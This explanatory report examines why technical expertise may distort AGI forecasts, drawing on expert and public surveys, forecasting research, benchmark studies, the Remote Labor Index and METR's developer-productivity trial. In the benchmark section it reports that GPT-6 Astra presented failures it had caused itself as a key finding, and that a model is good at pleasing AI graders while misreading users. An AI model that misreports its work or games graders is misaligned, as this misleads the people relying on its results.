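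In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on a test rated AI as more capable at tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane, and were less afraid of it. Each extra correct answer went with a capability rating 0.07 points higher, but with interest in AI products only 0.04 points lower. The capability ratings were a side result, but they matter more for AGI forecasts. A programmer may find nothing magical in a chatbot and prefer a human for many jobs, and still expect more of AI than the average person does.

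### Experts and the public

Most participants in those studies were ordinary consumers. AI specialists are clearly more enthusiastic than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) compared surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at at least one of 21 AI conferences. Both groups were surveyed in the second half of 2024.

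| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will probably benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive impact on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers | 51% | 19% |
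| Today's AI would write songs better than professional songwriters | 16% | 14% |

This doesn't contradict the finding about AI literacy, because wanting to use AI for a task is different from expecting it to benefit the country. "Expert" also has a broad meaning here. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so some of these experts may never have trained a model.

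The experts' optimism probably comes partly from better information. They are as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections, and slightly more of them worry about inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). Someone who simply liked AI would probably have rated it better on both. The experts are most optimistic relative to the public about medicine, jobs and the economy, where they may know of uses that most people haven't encountered.

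But differences among the experts are hard to explain by information alone. 63% of the men expected a positive impact, compared with 36% of the women. Men and women in the field may specialise in different subjects, but it seems unlikely that one group knows so much less than the other. Experts at private companies were also somewhat more positive than those at universities, at 63% against 55%. The large share of men in the sample explains little of the gap with the public. If half the experts had been women, about 50% would have expected a positive impact instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

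Nobody can yet say whether the experts or the public are right, and some of the questions can never be settled because "positive" combines a prediction with a judgement of what is good. Two people who expect the same future could answer differently. The rows on jobs show how much enthusiasm about AI can differ from expecting it to have large effects. The public rates AI's abilities lower than the experts do, but is much more likely to expect it to reduce employment. If the number of jobs does not fall, the public will have overestimated AI's effect on employment by more than the experts did.

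The Forecasting Research Institute's newer LEAP survey, from spring 2026, found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. Superforecasters need not have any training in AI, yet they were more optimistic than the experts, which suggests that the experts' optimism does not come only from working in AI.

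Members of the public on this panel were also far more positive than those Pew surveyed, perhaps because of who joined the panel or because attitudes had changed. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reported that about half of American adults thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. On the LEAP panel, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of the experts thought so. But 72.7% of the experts expected people to get better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public.

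The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. These ratings don't measure whether the effects will be good. Experts expected AI to be more important than the public did, though not much more than skilled forecasters from outside the field did.

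### Judging one's own results

People who know how AI fails might be expected to notice when it gives them a wrong answer. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, using 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

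Participants scored 12.98 on average, compared with 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI. They estimated their own scores at 16.50 on average. The researchers summarise this as an improvement of three points and an overestimate of four, but both differences are about 3.5 points. The average estimate was therefore about twice as far above the earlier sample's average as the actual score was.

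The team then repeated the experiment with a promised bonus for accurate estimates, and with its own group working without AI:

| Group | Participants | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

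Using ChatGPT raised people's scores, but people without AI overestimated themselves about as much. The title of Aalto University's press article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading.

Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated themselves by much more than the strongest, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the scores were closer together and the researchers no longer found the effect in their statistical model.

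The participants also overestimated ChatGPT. Before the test they thought it would solve about 16.5 of the problems on its own, and afterwards they thought it would have solved 17.7. It averaged 13.65 in 100 trial runs. A few impossible answers above 20 seem to have distorted the participants' averages, but the estimates also rose among groups whose answers look normal. Working with the model for about an hour made people's estimates of its ability less accurate. Experienced programmers have made a similar mistake about how much time AI saves them.

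The result about AI literacy bears most directly on technical education. At the end of the test, participants answered a 31-item questionnaire on their technical understanding of AI, their ability to assess it critically and their practical use of it. Those who reported more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

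That claim is too strong. A correlation of 0.2 means that reported understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's overestimates. The questionnaire also measures what people say they know. People who tend to overrate themselves will probably overstate both their knowledge of AI and their number of correct answers, which would produce the correlation even if real knowledge had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the problem with self-reports, but they did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, which could have helped them check for this.

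Tully's multiple-choice tests would have been a better measure, but nobody seems to have combined them with this kind of experiment. The results support the more modest finding that people who considered themselves technically knowledgeable scored no better with ChatGPT than others, and were no better at judging their scores. In the second study their confidence was also a slightly poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

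### Knowing how a system works and predicting its progress

Forecasting requires different knowledge from engineering. An engineer may know exactly how a training program adjusts a model's parameters but be unable to calculate from this when a model will be able to run a company's accounts. The date also depends on how much money investors provide, which new methods researchers find, how many mistakes customers will accept, and what the forecaster counts as success.

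Knowing that a language model works by predicting text can support opposite forecasts. One engineer reasons that a model that only predicts text can't do original mathematics. Another reasons that predicting text well enough requires every kind of thinking, so AGI must be close.

The best-known study of expert forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over roughly two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts did little better than someone who gives each answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extend past trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened.

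Tetlock found that specialists forecast events in their own subject no more accurately than experts from other subjects who followed the news. Some knowledge helped, since the experts easily beat students who had read only a short briefing, but beyond a certain point more knowledge added almost nothing. How people thought made a larger difference. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones, and they did worst on long-term forecasts in their own field, because they knew enough to find support for the big idea almost anywhere.

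Tetlock's result concerned politics, and trends in computing are more regular than elections. But the near-equal accuracy of AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament fits his result. So do the answers to LEAP's question about software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert expected AI to complete these with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts predicted that AI would manage tasks of 3.4 hours, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. A new model in the Forecasting Research Institute's report had already passed the public's figure, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Following AI closely seems to have helped a little, but specialist training gave the experts no advantage over the superforecasters.

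Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the good intuitions of firefighters and nurses, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander who has seen hundreds of burning buildings meets both conditions, but someone who picks shares or predicts politics years ahead does not, however confident they feel.

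Much of the daily work on AI meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher changes a setting, sees within hours or days whether the model improved, and repeats this hundreds of times. Forecasting a benchmark score a year ahead partly meets them. Scores often follow a trend, but a new training method can break it, as happened with OpenAI's o3. A person who forecasts once a year will also get only about 30 results in a career.

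Forecasters can't have learned from experience which signs come before AGI, because it has never happened. Feedback on a forecast for 2040 won't arrive until 2040, and may not be clear even then. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have real skill in some parts of their job and none in others, and don't notice where their skill ends. A researcher whose hunches about training runs are usually right may feel equally sure about when AGI will arrive.

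The two conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can also write down a trend, work out what it implies and check the result against a rule such as "no change". Yearly contests like AI Digest's give people scores to learn from, at least for short-term questions. The conditions also explain underestimates by an untrained intuition just as well as overestimates.

### Using skill to defend a belief

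A more worrying possibility is that technical ability makes bias worse, because a clever person can find better arguments for what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed some participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

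| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream made things worse, because the rash improved for 75% of the people who used it (223 of 298) and 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128). It can seem to work at first because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. More numerate people were more often right.

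The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the most numerate were the most divided. Kahan's team concluded that the most numerate people did the full calculation only when the quick answer was unwelcome.

This result became famous but has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's answers but did not find more bias among the numerate. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, disputed whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that such failures to replicate could come from small samples that didn't represent the American public.

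Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They asked a representative sample of 2,355 Americans about five political topics, including gun control. The sample was twice the size of the original, and one of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that it was suitable. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and this advantage was practically the same at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate even when the answer was unwelcome. The paper also counted ten earlier attempts by other teams to replicate the original finding, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

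So skill with numbers doesn't seem to make people more biased, but it doesn't remove the bias either. An engineer who hopes for AGI soon will probably read a table of results more accurately than a layperson with the same hope, but may still lean towards the hopeful reading. This extends a finding about politics to AI, and nobody appears to have run the experiment with AI results. Kahan's team stressed that few factual questions ever become signs of loyalty to a group. The date of AGI may have become one in some circles, both among people who dismiss AI and among people who expect AGI soon.

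How evidence is presented may matter more than the reader's ability. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people similar tables on a divisive subject, then showed them the same table again with help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People evidently rely on their beliefs more when checking takes effort, and checking a claim about a new AI model often takes days.

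### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested another way that closeness to a technology affects confidence in it. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, he interviewed many of the people who had designed, bought and criticised them. The designers knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures, and had some doubts. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or favoured bombers doubted the figures most. Officials and officers in between, who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had not produced them, had the fewest doubts.

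MacKenzie sketched a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, without using measurements. This group forms a dip in the graph, which he called the certainty trough. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later studied climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) and found that the pattern didn't always hold. Some modellers were less alert to their models' weaknesses than scientists who worked with observations, partly because they had put years into the models and partly because no one person had built a whole model.

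The trough could plausibly apply to AI. The researchers who train a model see its failed runs and odd mistakes. Software engineers and managers who build products on the model mostly see it after those problems have been reduced, and their careers depend on it. They have enough technical education to sound authoritative about AGI, but they see little of the evidence that might make them hesitate.

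No published study seems to have tested this. Pew's experts at private companies were more positive than those at universities, but a private company may build AI or just use it, and being positive is different from being certain. In the logic experiment, people who reported more practical experience with AI were more confident in their answers, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.22. That fits the idea that AI users are confident, but the experiment did not compare them with people who build the models.

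The earliest predicted dates for AGI come from the heads of the companies that make the models, which looks like evidence against the certainty trough. We could group chief executives with the committed officials instead of the designers, but if we can reclassify people whenever their opinions don't fit, the theory can explain any result. To test it properly, researchers would define the groups in advance, ask model developers, heavy users and sceptics for probabilities on the same short-term questions, and compare their confidence with how often they were right.

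## Inferring ability at work from test scores

Many forecasts of AGI infer too much from test results. For example, if a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a test made from real software, a forecaster may conclude that it can nearly do a software engineer's job, since fixing bugs is a large part of that job. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the score is accurate, because the bugs in the test may be easier than those at work, and engineers do much more than fix bugs.

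### How a test differs from a job

The bugs in this example come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, then writes a change to the code. The bug counts as fixed if the changed code passes all of a set of automated tests.

Most of the faults are small. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the people who checked the problems estimated that an experienced engineer would fix 39% of the faults within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. They had also thrown out more than two-thirds of the problems they started with, for reasons such as unclear descriptions or unfair tests. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it leaves only faults that somebody has already described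 clearly. At work, an engineer often has to find out what a customer means before writing any code.

Other benchmarks have similar limits because a computer usually has to grade them. Developers want to test each new model quickly, which restricts them to tidy tasks with a definite end, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Its main example is GDPval, which OpenAI and hundreds of experts built from real tasks in many occupations. GPT-5.2 did as well as the experts on these tasks, but by February 2026 AI had barely affected the economy.

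Benchmark tasks also tend to come with all the information a model needs and not much else. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark built by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the relevant facts are scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts, and the projects would take people several weeks. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

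A model can meet most of the criteria for a set of tasks and still complete very few of the tasks. Epoch AI found this when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a colleague had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

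Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. However, Epoch AI had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it removes each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job.

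Even a model that can do every task listed for a job might not replace the worker, because the list is probably incomplete. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that writes better podcast questions than the staff do. The staff would still have to understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. People who say that a job "is just" one activity and predict when AI will master it will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

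### Leaked answers and training for the test

A score can also exaggerate how well a model does the kind of task being tested. A model's training data may include a benchmark's problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on the fix for a bug may reproduce that fix without being able to fix a similar bug in unfamiliar software.

Brand and Denain consider the risk of contamination high for SWE-bench Verified because all twelve projects are public, half of the faults date from 2020 or earlier, and the set has not changed since its creation. They didn't measure how much contamination raises the scores. On a related benchmark, a model did better on faults reported after its training data ended than on earlier ones, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. That comparison used few problems, and the newer ones may have been easier.

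Developers can also raise a score by targeting the test itself, either by training a model on problems that closely resemble those in the test or by improving the software that lets the model search and edit files. Custom software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2% with no change to the model. Customers can benefit from such software too, but only if it also suits their own projects.

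A model can also score well with a grader without doing what a user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what the user asked for. This is one person's assessment, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

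### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026 METR, the research group that measures time horizons, published a direct comparison between automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified and human judgement. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the changes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to autumn 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It asked them to apply their normal standards but to ignore missing tests, which slightly favoured the AI.

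METR based its main results on the 265 of the 296 changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. It assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed, and their reviews of the 31 that failed suggested that this was nearly always true.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste rather than bad code. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%.

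Suppose a model attempts 100 faults. 58 of its changes pass the automatic tests, and the maintainers approve 23.

Automatic score: 58 / 100 = 58%

Raw approval rate: 23 / 100 = 23%

Adjusted approval rate: 23% / 68% ≈ 34%

The adjustment reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. These are invented round numbers, but they match the average gaps that METR found across the five models. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from AI about as often as good code from people, which may not be exactly right.

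Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked, but the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

METR concludes that someone who reads the benchmark score as the share of real faults a model can fix will overestimate how useful the model is without human feedback. It does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR also thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

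Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer, cited METR's finding when it released a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which a model must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the right text, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of those warnings would go to the new place.

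In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a later version of the benchmark. Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, but the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 shows fast improvement on the kind of quality that the older tests missed.

### The Remote Labor Index

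*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people on whole pieces of paid work. It uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed, including architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

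In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost, or 1.2%. The evaluators judged 45.6% of the AI submissions to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete. Some agents delivered corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By the end of that year the best score on SWE-bench Verified was above 80%, so anyone who had used that score to judge how well agents could do computer work in general would have badly overestimated them.

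A year later they would have been much less wrong. The table lists some later results in rising order. The results up to Claude Fable 5 are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the rest are from Anthropic.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
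| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the increase came from a better setup. Before testing Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the $200 a professional had been paid for the median project. But the setup can't explain most of the differences between models, since GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the projects with a similar one.

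The index depends on human evaluators, which seems to matter a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic score can show which model is better without accurately measuring how much work either can do.

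Human evaluators can miss things too. In the original study they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each submission, and Mazeika and colleagues expected them to agree less often as AI work became more complex. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. An agent that completed all 240 projects could still be worse than people at much of the remote work that companies pay for.

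The gap between benchmarks and paid work was therefore real, and it narrowed quickly. Someone who looked only at coding scores in October 2025 would have overestimated what AI could do for a freelancer's clients. But expecting the 2.5% to stay low for years would also have been a mistake, given the progress over the next thirteen months.

### Why programmers and mathematicians are exposed

Most people who build benchmarks work in computing, as do many who forecast AGI. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government list of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

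Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the work in management and 70% of the work in law is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management and 0.3% concern law, so a lack of computer work doesn't explain the imbalance. They attribute it to convenience. Benchmark builders favour work where they can easily write down the task and check the answer, whereas nobody can tell within an hour whether a manager reorganised a department well.

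Programmers and mathematicians may find that benchmark scores describe their own work fairly well, and assume they describe other people's work equally well. Progress is also fastest in their fields, because developers can use automatic checks of code and mathematics to train models as well as to test them. A programmer may watch AI take over tasks that took years to learn, and conclude that jobs that seem simpler will soon follow, even where a computer can't check the work.

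The programmers' view has some merit because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, software is useful in almost every field, so a model that gets better at writing it can also speed up accounting or research. Programmers are also in a good position to notice the gap between test scores and ability at work, as the maintainers in METR's study did. Wang and colleagues counted benchmark tasks, not people's beliefs, so their results show why technical people could easily make this mistake, but not that they make it more often than others.

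Benchmarks are narrow partly because researchers once expected too little of AI. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* points out that people who worked on language models in 2016 rarely thought of the models as doing economically useful work, so they may have deliberately built cheap and simple tests. Models then improved faster than the tests did, and high scores on tests designed for much weaker systems could easily make AI look readier for work than it was.

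### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a broader version of the error. Mitchell argued that people treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, when it may lead no further. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody could have extended it into a machine that understood a newspaper. Mitchell cited Stuart Dreyfus, brother of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared calling such success a first step to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

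Mitchell listed three other fallacies. One is to assume that tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and that hard ones are hard. Another is to describe programs and tests in terms that overstate what the programs can do. A high score on a "reading comprehension" benchmark shows that a program can answer the benchmark's questions, which it might do without comprehending much. The last is to assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain and could work just as well without a body.

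The best reply to her main argument is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single recent model can prove theorems, write software and complete freelance projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also controls robots much better than its predecessor, including on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. If progress on one ability did not carry over to others, a general model should not beat the specialised ones.

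One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on a wide range of tasks. From a single request, the model worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about public building projects for equipment sellers, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of many tasks in them.

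These results considerably weaken Mitchell's claim about narrow tasks. A defender of the claim could answer that companies now train models on so many kinds of work that a model may become broadly capable by learning separate skills, without the general understanding that people have. That might be true, but it matters less for forecasts about jobs, because an employer who wants a floor plan doesn't need to know which kind of intelligence produced it.

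Her other warnings have held up better. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not harder for AI. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The index's projects also come from only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, although its name suggests that it covers all remote work.

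### Impressive and useful

At the end of 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, remarked that models were becoming more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace that those with long timelines do. Benchmark scores kept rising, yet companies still needed nearly all of their staff.

The remark implies that usefulness grows more slowly than test scores, but a gap between them could also have a simpler cause. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, which may reduce the length of the tasks they can handle by a constant factor. If the tasks models can handle at work are one-eighth as long as those they can handle in tests, and both lengths double every six months, then usefulness is always three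 doublings, or 18 months, behind the tests but grows just as fast.

In METR's study, maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, which is some evidence for Patel's view. But the estimate is uncertain, and when METR counted only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a far larger margin of error.

So far, 2026 supports only part of the remark. The automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, which suggests customers found the models useful. Neither development fits the long timelines. But in November, after a year in which models achieved spectacular results in mathematics, Epoch AI still could not hand over most of its test tasks to any model.

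Epoch AI's experience also suggests why a model's usefulness might seem to lag and then catch up suddenly. While a model's work is 65% right, someone has to check all of it and fix the rest, so using the model may save little time. Once the work is reliably good enough, that person can stop doing the task. The model may have improved only slightly between those two points, as probably happened with Epoch AI's charts.

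## Judging AI by one's own use of it

Programmers often judge AI by how much it seems to help them, since many use it for hours a day on real work. But a programmer usually does each task once, with or without AI, and can only guess how long the other way would have taken.

People can overestimate how much time AI saves them for several reasons. Work that takes less effort can seem to take less time. People may remember when a model wrote a whole feature in two minutes and forget the small requests it got wrong. They may also count the time they spent waiting for the code but leave out the half-hour they spent reading, testing and repairing it.

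People can also like a tool that saves them little time. Of 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. These engineers evidently distinguished liking the tool from saving time with it, but someone who heard only about their satisfaction could easily think it had transformed their work.

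### The ELIZA effect

Fluent writing can make a program seem to understand more than it does, which researchers now call the ELIZA effect. The name comes from a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether they had come for help because they were unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

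In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's language model LaMDA, concluded from long conversations with it that it was sentient. Google rejected his claim and later dismissed him, and most AI researchers also disagreed with him. His case shows that working on the technology doesn't rule out the effect, but not that engineers are especially prone to it.

A milder form of the effect matters more for forecasts. A model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so a user who doesn't check the answer may overestimate the model's ability. People did this in the logic experiment after using ChatGPT for an hour.

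### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers have to compare similar tasks done with and without AI to find out how wrong programmers are about its effect on their productivity. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The average project was about ten years old and had over a million lines of code.

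Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers expected AI to save time, and after the study they still believed it had, but it had made them slower. The right-hand column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

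| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

METR's (2026) report on a follow-up gives the trial's confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time with AI. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these developers were slower with AI, but it doesn't show precisely by how much.

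A simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%. But by chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the change in time is eᵇ − 1. A 19% slowdown corresponds to b ≈ 0.17.

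The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but people find it much easier to report how long they have just spent on a task than to estimate how long it would have taken in other circumstances. Screen recordings confirmed the reports. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' own times.

The developers were also good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with and without AI. They knew their own work well but misjudged how AI affected their speed.

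The outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', even though the experts had read a detailed description of the trial and their pay depended on their accuracy. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third up to $100. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. Three of the five were that AI helped less on tasks a developer already knew how to do, made more mistakes in large, complicated projects, and lacked information that the developers had never written down. One developer mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, but the model didn't have that information.

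Another explanation is that AI's suggestions were often unusable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. In a 119-minute task, that would be about 11 minutes and 5 minutes, probably in pieces short enough to forget.

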